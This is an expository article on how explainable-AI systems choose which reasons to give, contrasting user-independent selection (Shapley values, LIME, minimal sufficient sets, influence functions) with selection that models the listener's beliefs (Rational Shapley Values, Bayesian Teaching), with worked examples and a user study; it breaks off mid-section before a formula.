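# Choosing what an AI system explains, with and without a model of the user's beliefs

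## Two ways of choosing what to explain

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field that tries to give people reasons for what AI systems do. For example, someone may want to know why a bank's model refused them a loan, or why a household robot left their cake on the patio. Much of the field's work goes into finding which inputs, rules or steps produced the output. This usually produces more true answers than anyone would want to hear, so the system also needs a way to choose among them.

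An AI system can choose what to explain with or without regard to the listener. A reflexive explainer looks at the AI model and the case at hand and names whatever mattered most, so everyone who asks about the same decision gets the same reply. A rational explainer also estimates what the listener already believes, predicts how each possible reply would change those beliefs, and gives the reply with the best expected result.

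The need to choose arises even with very simple models. In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) built an agent that advised people on running a simulated nuclear power plant. The agent took its advice from a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the plant's readings in which every branch ends in an action. Every test on the path to an action is a true reason for it. For example, the agent might advise adding water to the steam generator because the water level is at or below 25, and also because of the readings the tree tested earlier. The agent gave only one reason, and Matarese and colleagues call the problem of picking it "explanation selection".

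Listing every cause is a poor way to avoid choosing among them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on explanation and concludes that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes and treat those as the explanation. Miller also describes an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, who asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about him made less extreme predictions, with higher grades for the 3-hour student and lower grades for the 31-hour one. The effect vanished in a follow-up study when the experimenters told people that the facts had been picked at random from the student's history. Listeners apparently assume that a speaker has a reason for including each detail, so adding irrelevant details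 to an explanation weakens the relevant ones. This assumption concerns conversation in general, though the experiment did not involve AI systems.

In Miller's terms, the *explainer* is the system that gives the explanation, and the *explainee*, or user, is the person who receives it. The *target model* is the AI model, plan or policy whose behaviour the user is asking about. The explainer and the target model may be the same program, as when a chatbot explains its own answer, or two separate programs.

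An *explanatory action* is anything the explainer can do to inform the user, such as naming a feature, showing an example, correcting a belief, asking a question or staying silent. Researchers in automated planning already treat a robot's behaviour as a sequence of actions with effects. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) adds explanatory actions to that sequence and gives them epistemic effects, meaning that they change what a person believes about the task and the robot.

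*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses two terms that are easy to confuse. A *mental model* is the user's own understanding of the AI system, and a *user model* is the computer's representation of that understanding. The user model is in the explainer and may be wrong about the user, just as the user's mental model may be wrong about the AI.

A user model has to cover both what people believe now and how their beliefs will change after an explanation. The part that predicts this change is the *listener model*. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) illustrates both parts with three housemates and a wet floor. There is a hole in the roof, and it rained overnight. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain, while Tom saw the rain but has been away and has not heard about the hole. Mary knows all this,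 so she explains the wet floor by telling Bob that it rained and telling Tom about the hole. Under the paper's definition, a statement explains a fact to a listener if, after revising their beliefs to include the statement, the listener believes the fact and their beliefs remain consistent. Mary can fail by misjudging what Bob knows or what he will conclude from what she tells him.

People do seem to choose in Mary's way. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, which Miller also recounts, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants picked causes they thought the listener didn't know. The listener was a researcher playing a part, so the experiment doesn't show how much a real listener would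 have gained from the explanations.

### The two rules

Let $m$ be the target model, $x$ the case, and $A$ the set of explanatory actions open to the explainer. The reflexive rule is

$$a_{\text{reflexive}} = \arg\max_{a \in A}\; s(a;\, m, x)$$

where $\arg\max$ means "the action for which this quantity is largest" and $s$ is a score that the explainer computes from the target model and the case. A typical score is the size of a feature's contribution to the output. No symbol in the formula stands for the user.

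The rational rule is

$$a_{\text{rational}} = \arg\max_{a \in A}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{b \sim u}\big[\,U(L(b, a);\, m, x)\,\big] - c(a)\Big)$$

Here $b$ is one possible state of the user's beliefs, and $u$ is the explainer's probability distribution over such states. The listener model $L$ takes $b$ and the action $a$ and returns the beliefs the user would hold afterwards. $U$ is the utility of those updated beliefs, for instance how well they would let the user predict what the target model does next. The last term, $c(a)$, is the reading time or attention the action requires. For each action, the explainer computes the utility of the updated beliefs in every state it considers possible, averages these utilities weighted by the probability of each state, and subtracts $c(a)$. It then chooses the action with the highest result.

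"Rational" here has its decision-theoretic meaning, choosing by expected utility, and does not describe how sensible the explanation sounds. The formula does not specify what $U$ rewards. A designer could write a $U$ that rewards accurate beliefs about the target model, in which case the explainer informs the user, or one that rewards beliefs convenient to the bank.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of four factors. The table shows each factor's contribution and the probability that the applicant already believes it weighed against them.

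| Factor | Contribution to the refusal | Probability that the user already counts it | Expected gain from naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 |
| Debt | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| Time at address | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 |
| Length of credit history | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 |

In this example, the explainer may name one factor, and naming any factor takes the same effort. The utility of the applicant's beliefs is the sum of the contributions of the factors they take into account, so an applicant who takes all four into account scores 1. The example uses the simplest possible listener model, in which an applicant who hears a factor named takes it into account from then on and changes no other belief.

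Before any explanation, the applicant's expected score is 0.38 + 0.27 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.72, so most of the refusal is already clear to them. The reflexive explainer picks the factor with the largest value in the contribution column. This is income, which raises the expected score to 0.74. The rational explainer picks the factor with the largest value in the last column, which is the contribution multiplied by the probability that the applicant does not yet count that factor. This is time at address, which raises the expected score to 0.90.

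Income is first in the reflexive ranking and last in the rational one. If naming a factor carries a penalty of 0.10 on the same scale, time at address is the only factor worth naming, and if the penalty is above 0.18, the rational explainer does best to stay silent. For a different applicant, who counts income with a probability of only 0.30, naming income gains 0.28, and both explainers name it.

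The rules also agree whenever the user is equally ignorant of every factor. If the applicant counts each factor with the same probability $p$, the expected gain from naming factor $i$ is its contribution $w_i$ times $(1 - p)$. This multiplier is the same for every factor, so it cannot change their order. With $p = 0.5$, the gains are 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and both rules choose income. In this sense, the reflexive rule is the rational rule with a flat user model, one that assigns the same probability to every factor. The equivalence requires that naming each factor carries the same penalty and that the listener model treats all factors alike. It also fails at $p = 1$, where the applicant has nothing left to learn. A rational explainer then says nothing if speaking carries any penalty, while a reflexive one still names income.

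So a designer who leaves the user out has still made an assumption about the user. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, argued that any interactive system has an implicit user model, if only through its builder's assumptions, and that such a model can be good enough when the users are alike. If a bank knew that all its applicants expected income and debt to matter, it could set the probabilities once and tell every applicant about time at address. That choice would follow the rational rule because it takes beliefs into account, so giving everyone the same explanation doesn't prove that the selection is reflexive.

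In the loan example, "equally ignorant" means only that the applicant is equally unsure which factors counted. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which evaluates explanations by the decisions they improve, considers a more ignorant person, who has no information about how the features or the AI's predictions relate to the outcome. This person has no basis for judging whether the prediction or the explanation is right. A listener model that assumes people take in every factor named would be too generous for this person.

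### Other names for the contrast

"Reflexive" and "rational" are not standard terms for these rules. Researchers have used several other pairs of names for similar contrasts, but none matches exactly.

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *introspective* from *extrospective* explanations. In its example, a robot has put a cake on the patio because the cake has to stay cool, it is too big for the fridge, and the patio is cold today. A user who asks why the cake is outside expected it to be somewhere else, such as the hallway, and this expected outcome is called the *foil*. An introspective explainer picks the most influential fact, the last step of the reasoning or the most specific rule, and might well report that the cake did not fit in the fridge. A user who already knew that, but did not know how cold it was outside, learns nothing new. An extrospective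 explainer keeps a record of its interactions with the user and offers the fact or rule with the least support in that record.

This comes close to the rational rule, but it ignores how much each item matters. In the loan example, time at address is the least-supported factor, so both methods choose it. If the probability for length of credit history were 0.05 instead of 0.50, they would choose differently. Credit history would then have the least support, but naming it would gain only 0.095, compared with 0.18 for time at address. Spillner and colleagues argue that for medical or legal problems, it may matter more that explanations are complete or the same for every user than that they are extrospective. This is a fair reason to prefer reflexive selection even when a good user model is available.

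Matarese and colleagues compare *classical* with *partner-aware* selection. Their classical agent names the most relevant test in the decision tree, but it keeps track of the tests it has mentioned and prefers new ones. The partner-aware agent predicts which action the person would take and names a test that separates that action from the one it recommends. The predicted action may reveal something about the person's beliefs, but it is not a model of them. *How much informative is your XAI?* (2023), from the same group, describes much the same contrast as classical versus *user-aware*.

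Logic-based planning distinguishes *monolithic* from *model-reconciling* explanations. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) defines a monolithic explanation as a minimal set of statements from the system's knowledge that together entail the fact being explained. If the system knows "p" and "if p then q", those two statements explain q, because neither entails q alone. The definition takes no account of the user and doesn't rank explanations, so when several minimal sets exist, it doesn't determine which one to give. Model-reconciling explanations take the user's knowledge into account and change it until the fact follows. The most similar approach for language models is agentic interpretability, which *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines partly by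 the model's use of a mental model of the user.

### Origins in expert systems and philosophy

Consulting a user model is decades older than the current names for it. Expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of the 1970s and 1980s, could already give limited explanations of their behavior. When the medical program MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could type "WHY?" to see the rule that needed it. MYCIN based this explanation on its rules and current goal, regardless of who asked.

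Kass and Finin argued that this was not enough, drawing on the philosopher Peter Achinstein. On Achinstein's account, to explain is to say something one believes to be a correct answer, with the intention that the hearer come to understand. The hearer need not understand, so a speaker can explain without considering the hearer at all. But Kass and Finin held that the quality of an explanation depends on how successful one can expect it to be in its context, which is the rational rule's expected utility in words. Forming that expectation requires some view of what the hearer believes and wants. They concluded that a system whose users differ in knowledge or goals needs an explicit model of each user. Their user models were broader than the one in the formula above because they covered goals, plans and preferences as well as beliefs. Shvo and colleagues name two systems of the 1980s and 1990s,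 BLAH and EDGE, that tailored explanations to a presumed user model.

A more radical version from philosophy holds that the hearer's beliefs determine whether something is an explanation at all. Its main source is Peter Gärdenfors. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 2013, though the paper dates from 1997) describes and criticises his 1988 account. In Gärdenfors's example, someone asks why Mr. Johansson has lung cancer. A close friend who knows that he worked in asbestos manufacturing needs to hear that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop the disease. Someone who knows about asbestos but not about Johansson needs to hear what his job was. Someone who knows neither needs to hear both.

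Formally, $X$ explains $E$ to a hearer if

$$\Pr\nolimits_E^-(E \mid X) > \Pr\nolimits_E^-(E) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(X) < 1$$

The superscript minus marks what the hearer would believe if they didn't know that $E$ happened. The first condition requires $X$ to make $E$ less surprising. The second rules out anything the hearer already knows for certain.

Chajewska and Halpern accepted that explanation depends on the hearer's beliefs, but they showed that the definition accepts far too many explanations. For example, "E happened and the coin landed heads" counts as an explanation of E and gets the highest possible score, because it makes E certain. Adding irrelevant facts to a good explanation does not lower its score either. The rational rule addresses both problems if its utility measures how well the user understands the target model. Repeating the outcome to someone who already knows it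 then adds no utility, and the rule penalizes irrelevant additions.

In their own account, Chajewska and Halpern assumed that the user knows exactly what the system knows. They called this assumption unrealistic and left modelling the user for later work. More recent definitions treat the user's knowledge separately from the system's. In the framework that *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) adopts for self-explaining systems, the explainer and the addressee each have their own model and beliefs. The addressee needs an explanation when their model and beliefs cannot account for what they observed, and the explainer has to find an addition to those beliefs that can.

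## Choosing from the AI model alone

Reflexive rules differ mainly in what they choose from. Some rank the features of a case, some search for a set of facts that guarantees the output, and others select training examples or single steps of the model's reasoning.

### Ranking features by contribution

Feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The most popular method uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's revenue among its members.

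Suppose a model predicts an 80% chance that a flight will be late on a day with a storm and a crowded airport. To calculate how much each fact contributed to the prediction, the explainer needs the model's average prediction when only some of these facts are fixed and the rest vary.

| Facts held fixed | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Storm | 50% |
| Crowded airport | 40% |
| Both | 80% |

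The explainer adds the facts in each possible order and records how far each one moves the prediction. If the storm comes first, it moves the prediction 20 points, from 30% to 50%. If it comes second, it moves the prediction 40 points, from 40% to 80%. The storm's Shapley value is the average, 30 points. The crowded airport adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 20. The two values sum to 50 points, the gap between the average prediction and this one.

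For any number of features, the value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a group of features that excludes $j$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the features in $S$ keep their actual values. The fraction is the share of orderings in which the features in $S$, and no others, come before $j$.

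The explainer ranks the features by the size of their values, ignoring the sign, and names the top one or the top few. For the late flight, it names the storm. The number of groups doubles with every added feature, so software usually estimates the values. KernelSHAP, part of the widely used SHAP package, does this by sampling groups. LIME, the main alternative, makes many small variations of the case, fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on them, and ranks the features by their coefficients.

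### Finding facts that guarantee the output

A set of facts about a case is sufficient if the model would give the same output whatever the other features were. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small tree that recognises Cattleya orchids. The tree tests whether a plant has fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and a growth pattern called sympodial. For a plant with all four features, "fragrant and sympodial" is sufficient, and so is "one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial". Both sets are minimal because removing any fact from either would make it insufficient, and the two-fact set is the smallest.

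According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), the usual way to find a minimal set in a neural network is to start with every feature and try deleting them one at a time. A feature stays deleted if a verification program confirms that the remaining features still guarantee the output, though this guarantee often covers only inputs close to the original. The result can depend on the order of the deletions. With the orchid, deleting fragrance first leads to the three-fact set, while deleting leaf count and then flower size leads to the two-fact set.

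Finding the smallest set is much harder. Even for decision trees, where the deletion procedure is fast, no polynomial-time algorithm can find it unless P equals NP, as *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) recounts. Practical explainers therefore often return a set that is minimal but larger than the smallest one.

### Choosing training examples and tree tests

An explainer can also point to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one training example had been absent. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of giving an example $z$ slightly more weight:

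$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

$L$ is the model's error on an example, and $\nabla L$ describes how that error changes with small changes in the model's parameters. $H$ describes how sharply the error over all the training data rises under such changes. The result estimates how much the error on the test case would change if $z$ counted for more. A negative value means that $z$ helped. The explainer computes this for every training example and shows the ones with the largest values. To check the estimates, Koh and Liang took the 500 examples with the largest values for one misread handwritten digit and retrained the model without each one in turn. The actual changes in error closely matched the predicted ones.

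With a decision tree, the candidates can be the tests on the path that the case followed. The explainer can score each test by how much it reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose that "add water" is the output for half of all training cases, 80% of those that pass the first test on the path, and all of those that pass the first two. The first test reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72, and the second reduces it to 0, so the explainer names the second. The classical agent in the power plant study worked similarly.

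A test on the path may be unnecessary. The orchid's path contains four tests, but two of the facts guarantee the answer. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the explanation it contains, even in the smallest possible tree for a function. They found redundant tests in trees from textbooks and in trees that algorithms had optimised for size. They also gave polynomial-time procedures for removing redundant tests, which an explainer could run before scoring the remaining tests.

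### What reflexive rules offer

A reflexive explainer doesn't use a model of the user's beliefs, so errors in such a model can't affect its explanations. Developers can also test those explanations without recruiting participants, as Koh and Liang did by retraining the model. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue that this kind of check should come before any other, because an explanation that misdescribes the model is useless however well it suits the user.

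The other advantage is a common record. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) points out that when a lender declines an application, the applicant wants to know why, and the supervisor wants to know whether the stated reason is the one that led to the decision. If the explanation is the same for every reader, the supervisor can recompute what the applicant received. However, KernelSHAP and LIME both rely on random sampling and can give different numbers each time they run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP. A bank that wants a common record therefore has to store the explanation or fix the random seed.

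### Repetition and the wrong question

In the loan example, a reflexive explainer named a factor that the applicant almost certainly knew about. Influence scores can cause a different kind of repetition, in which the same training examples are used to explain many predictions. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places, so each appeared about ten times on average. Many were outliers or mislabelled, because examples that the model gets badly wrong have a large effect on everything it learns. Someone who asked about several unrelated predictions could keep seeing the same odd image.

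Barshan and colleagues divided each example's influence by its effect on the model as a whole, which raised the number of different images to 26,430. This improvement needs no user model, but the method still ignores which images the user has already seen.

People who ask "why?" often have a particular alternative in mind. Bove and colleagues cite a design workshop for a diagnostic tool that initially showed feature attributions. Many of the doctors interviewed said they would prefer alternative hypotheses. The logical methods define the difference precisely. The answer to "Why is this a Cattleya?" is a set of facts that guarantees the classification, such as fragrance and sympodial growth. The answer to "Why isn't it some other orchid?" is a minimal set of facts whose change would reverse the classification. Changing sympodial growth alone would reverse it, as would changing fragrance together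 with either leaf count or flower size.

Audemard and colleagues proved that, for a decision tree, an algorithm can list all the answers to the "why not" question in polynomial time. A reflexive explainer can handle this question when the model has only two outputs, because there is only one possible foil. If the model has twenty possible diagnoses, somebody has to tell the explainer which one the doctor expected.

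### When several explanations are correct

Audemard and colleagues also report an image of a handwritten digit with 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient explanations, some of which share few pixels. Preferring the shortest does not always help, because the number of shortest explanations can also grow exponentially. They suggest summaries instead, such as the facts that appear in every sufficient set, or how often each fact appears. For the orchid, sympodial growth is in both sets, but it is not sufficient by itself, so a user who wants a complete reason still needs one of the two sets. The target model supports both equally, so an explainer that consults only that model has to choose by length or by something arbitrary, such as the order in which it deletes facts.

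The same problem arises one level up, in the choice of method. Recent comparisons find a good deal of disagreement:

- Pratama and Tseng applied SHAP and LIME to a credit-risk model. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but the correlation between their orderings was only 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical order, and it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.
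- *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a gradient-based method to rank the same candidate explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions. The two rankings agreed moderately overall but had the same explanation in first place only about a fifth of the time.
- Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of scoring training examples, using seven language models and five tasks. The rankings from gradient-based methods had almost no correlation with those from methods that measure similarity of meaning.

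Attribution methods sometimes agree much more closely. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which ranked columns in relational databases, found high agreement among most methods on regression tasks. Agreement increased as the comparison included more of the ranking, so the result is less reassuring for an explainer that names only the top-ranked feature.

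*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods indicates a defect only when they measure the same quantity, and often they do not. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes the differences to how methods treat correlated features and features that work in combination. For example, suppose either of two sensors would have set off an alarm by itself, and both detected smoke. A method that removes one sensor at a time gives each a score of zero, because the alarm would have sounded anyway. Shapley values split the credit equally. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, and nothing in the alarm system shows which one the user asked.

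### The user a reflexive rule assumes

The designer must make any of these choices that the model doesn't determine, and the settings suit some readers better than others. The choice of reference case shows this most clearly. The late-flight calculation started from the average over all days, 30%, so it explains why today is worse than an ordinary day. An airport dispatcher during a stormy week might instead compare today with other stormy days, for which the average prediction is 50%. The storm's Shapley value is then zero, and the crowded airport becomes the top reason, with all 30 remaining points, even though the model and the flight are the same.

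An attribution also depends on its vocabulary, the list of features to which it can assign importance. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) grouped ages into 12 bands without changing the trained income-prediction model. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, and in some cases its rank changed by as many as 20 places. Merging racial categories could reduce the importance assigned to race to almost nothing, so a lender worried about a lawsuit could choose a vocabulary that hides the model's reliance on race.

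Patel's results suggest that such large changes in rank are not typical. In a similar test on 120 people, the number for age changed substantially for 45% to 94% of them, depending on the bands, without any change in the predicted class. But the order of the features barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same, so an explainer that names only the leading features would usually have given the same answer. Patel also points out that banding alters the input to the model, so the model's behaviour accounts for part of the change.

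The preference for minimal sets also depends on an assumption about the reader, since Izza and colleagues justify short explanations by the cognitive limits of human decision makers. Pratama and Tseng's system passes four leading factors to a language model and asks for two or three sentences without numbers. That may suit an applicant, but an analyst looking for faults in the model would probably want the numbers. Influence scores repeatedly return outliers, which Barshan and colleagues note may be just what a developer needs for debugging but a poor explanation for an end user.

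This argument refutes the claim that a reflexive explanation is neutral between readers, but reflexive and rational selection still differ. The designer's assumptions are about readers in general and don't change when a particular reader knows more or less than expected. They are also easier to inspect than a program's changing estimate of someone's beliefs. For example, a bank can publish its reference case and feature list, and a critic can recompute the attribution with different ones.

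### Rational Shapley Values

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, proposes letting the user determine the reference case. He criticises what he calls "explanatory objectivism", the assumption that an explanation's quality doesn't depend on its context. His method keeps the Shapley formula but changes the group of cases it compares the user with.

Three inputs define that group:

- the outcome the user wants to compare with, such as approval instead of refusal
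- the features to hold fixed, typically ones the user cannot change or does not want in the explanation
- the distribution from which the other features take their values, which may or may not respect correlations and causal links between features

The procedure also takes the user's utility function, which gives the value of each action under each possible outcome, and credence function, which gives the user's degree of belief in those outcomes. For each of several candidate groups, it computes Shapley values, updates the user's credences on those values, finds the action with the highest expected utility, and records that utility as the group's reward. The user receives the attribution with the highest reward.

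Watson illustrates the effect with Ruth, an invented loan applicant. Her predicted chance of success is 0.73, just under the bank's threshold of 0.74. The average applicant scores 0.70, so ordinary Shapley values explain why she did slightly better than average, which doesn't help someone who has been refused. Watson compares her instead with successful applicants who have similar demographics. The length of her loan, about double the average for that group, now counts against her, while the amount she asked for counts slightly in her favour. Ruth would rather change the terms of the loan than save more, so she can act on this explanation.

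But age has a larger negative value than loan length in Ruth's results. If an explainer ranked features by the size of their values, its explanation would be that she is too young. The method chooses a comparison group and returns a value for every feature, but someone still has to decide which feature to mention.

Preferences alone can change the attribution. Watson imagines two patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical medical measurements and a high predicted risk from diabetes. Bert cannot tolerate a low-carbohydrate diet, and Ernie cannot tolerate a low-fat one. For Bert, the chosen comparison group gives body mass index an attribution of 95 and blood pressure 29. For Ernie, the attributions are 43 and 67. Each set of attributions supports the diet that the patient can tolerate. Beliefs can matter in the same way. Two laboratories with the same goals may need different explanations of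 a genetic prediction if one already has evidence that some of the pathways are not worth pursuing.

One worry is that users will search for comparisons that confirm what they hope. Watson replies that there may be no cases matching the user's description, that small groups give unstable estimates which proper testing would expose, and that stating the inputs openly makes manipulation harder. These precautions are sensible, but another of his examples suggests that the problem is partly in the reward itself. A young Black defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Suing is worth 5 if the program is biased and −1 if it is not, and doing nothing is worth 0. The defendant initially thinks bias is as likely as not, so suing already has an expected utility of 2. Watson prefers the rational attribution because it makes bias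 look more likely and so raises this figure. But the defendant would have sued anyway, so the reward goes up without improving the decision. It would go up just as much if the program were fair and the comparison misleading.

The method is also hard to use because it calls for explicit utilities and credences, which Watson acknowledges may not be available. He suggests that users could rank the attributions informally instead. His demonstrations use benchmark datasets and invented users, so they show that the attributions change but not that real people make better decisions with them. The credences concern the outcomes of the user's actions, such as whether a shorter loan would be approved. The method doesn't record which features the user already takes into account, so it may still give the most weight to something the user knew before asking.

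## Choosing examples by simulating what a learner will infer

Bayesian Teaching, a framework that draws on cognitive science, chooses explanations by modelling the user's beliefs about the AI model, which Watson's method leaves out. The explainer picks a true conclusion about the AI model that the user should reach, simulates what a user would infer from each possible explanation, and favours the explanations most likely to lead to that conclusion. The framework suits examples particularly well because people have to infer the point of a training image or a demonstration of a robot at work, so whoever chooses the example has to predict what they will infer.

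Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the rule as

$$P_T(x \mid T) = \frac{P_L(T \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x' \in \Omega} P_L(T \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

They divide it into four parts:

- The *target*, $T$, is the conclusion the user should reach, such as "the classifier will call this a flagpole".
- The *explanation*, $x$, is whatever the user sees. The explainer picks it from a pool of candidates, $\Omega$.
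- The *learner model*, $P_L(T \mid x)$, gives the probability that the user would assign to the target after seeing $x$.
- The *teacher model*, $P_T(x \mid T)$, is the explainer itself. It gives the probability of choosing $x$ to convey $T$.

The remaining term, $P(x)$, is a weight that the designer assigns to each candidate in advance, usually lower for explanations that are long or hard to take in. It serves the same purpose as the penalty $c(a)$ in the rational rule, but it multiplies instead of subtracting. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. An explainer that always gives the most probable explanation follows a version of the rational rule in which utility is the user's confidence in the target. It can also draw explanations at random according to their probabilities, which gives a rough idea of how good the near-best ones are.

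### Two hypotheses and three examples

Suppose an email filter flags messages that contain links. A user who has noticed some flagged messages gives a probability of 0.8 to the rule that the filter flags messages from unknown senders, and 0.2 to the link rule. They assume that the filter follows its rule, whichever it is, nine times out of ten. The explainer can show them one of three flagged messages, all of which contain a link.

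| Sender of the flagged message | Chance of a flag under the link rule | Chance of a flag under the sender rule | User's belief in the link rule afterwards | Probability that the explainer shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| A colleague with a new address | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| A close friend | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

For the friend's message, the learner model multiplies each starting belief by the chance of a flag, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the link rule and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the sender rule. The link rule's share is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69. The last column divides each belief by the sum of all three and rounds the result. The three messages illustrate the link rule equally well, so an explainer that looked only at the filter would have no reason to prefer any of them. The friend's message is best because it is the one that the user's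 own theory can't easily explain.

With only two hypotheses, the same message is best whatever the user's starting belief, though that belief affects how far each message moves them. Someone who already gave the link rule 0.8 should still see the friend's message. The starting belief affects the choice once the user can be wrong in more than one way. Suppose the filter might also be flagging whatever arrives at night, and the explainer can show one of two flagged messages with links, one from a friend at night and the other from a stranger at noon. A user who gives the sender rule 0.7 and the night rule 0.1 would give the link rule 0.53 after seeing the friend's message and only 0.22 after seeing the stranger's. For a user who gives the night rule 0.7 and the sender rule 0.1, the two figures swap.

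The calculation depends on the learner model. A user who didn't look at the sender's name would learn nothing from the friend's message. Like Kass and Finin, Yang and colleagues hold that designers who leave out a learner model still assume one. For example, they interpret LIME as assuming that people can reconstruct the AI model's decision boundary from a set of feature weights. They also warn that an inaccurate learner model produces unreliable and confusing explanations. Making the assumption explicit at least makes it possible to test.

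### An image classifier and its simulated user

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, ran such a test with 631 people recruited online. For each of 150 photographs, participants guessed which of two labels an image classifier had given it. They never learned whether their guesses were right. The classifier, a widely used neural network called ResNet-50, had mislabelled 100 of the photographs. For example, it had labelled a barn with a weathervane as a flagpole.

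An explanation consisted of four training images, two from each category. To choose them, the researchers built a simulated user from ResNet-50 itself, replacing its last layer with one that could classify a photograph from four examples. For each photograph, they could choose from about a million combinations. A combination's score was the probability that the simulated user would give the photograph the same label as the classifier. "Helpful" sets scored above 0.8, while "random" sets had scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some participants also saw saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a classification, and some saw no explanation at all.

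The table compares the simulation accuracy of the group without explanations with that of the group that had helpful examples and saliency maps. Simulation accuracy is how often participants correctly predicted the classifier's label.

| | No explanation (76 people) | Helpful examples and maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs the classifier got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Photographs the classifier got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
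| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly predicted that the classifier would choose the category they would have chosen themselves. Yang and colleagues call this *belief projection*. Someone who recognised every object and always projected would score 100% in the first row, 0% in the second and 33% overall. In support of this reading, the more familiar the categories were, the better people predicted the classifier's correct answers and the worse they predicted its mistakes.

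The explanations made people project only slightly less, and overall accuracy with them was just 5 points above a coin toss. The gain also depends on the unusually high number of classifier errors in the test. Explanations raised accuracy by about 11 points on the classifier's errors and lowered it by about 6 on its correct answers. If those effects carried over to an ordinary stream of photographs, the explanations would lower overall accuracy for any classifier that is right more than about 64% of the time. They would still help someone whose job is to catch errors.

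Choosing examples may also have contributed little to the improvement. Across all the conditions, people who saw examples did no better than people who saw none, whether the classifier was right or wrong. The improvement on errors came with the saliency maps. Yang and colleagues derive these maps from Bayesian Teaching too, by treating pixels as very small examples, but the "learner" in that derivation is the unmodified classifier. They note that the result is mathematically equivalent to RISE, an existing attribution method. So a reflexive explainer could have produced the same maps.

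Among the people who saw examples, helpful sets led to better predictions than random ones when the classifier was right, but there was no significant difference when it was wrong. Similarly, the simulated user's scores predicted human accuracy on correctly labelled photographs but had no relation to it on mislabelled ones. This is probably because the simulated user was built from the classifier. Four well-chosen pictures may lead a near copy of ResNet-50 to label a barn as a flagpole, even though a person can still recognize the barn.

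In a separate study, people preferred the helpful sets to random ones by a small margin and to deliberately misleading ones by a large margin. All participants in the helpful conditions saw the same 150 sets, so the experiment tested a model of people in general, not of each individual.

### Comparing the explanation with one's own

A year later, in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) acknowledged that the simulated user's predictions had correlated only weakly with what people did, and that the simulation had left out belief projection. They replaced it with a learner model based on psychology. In this model, people start by assuming that the AI will judge as they do. They then compare the AI's explanation with the one they would have given for each possible answer, and shift towards the answer whose explanation it resembles.

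For a photograph $x$, a saliency map $e$ and a possible label $c$, the formula is

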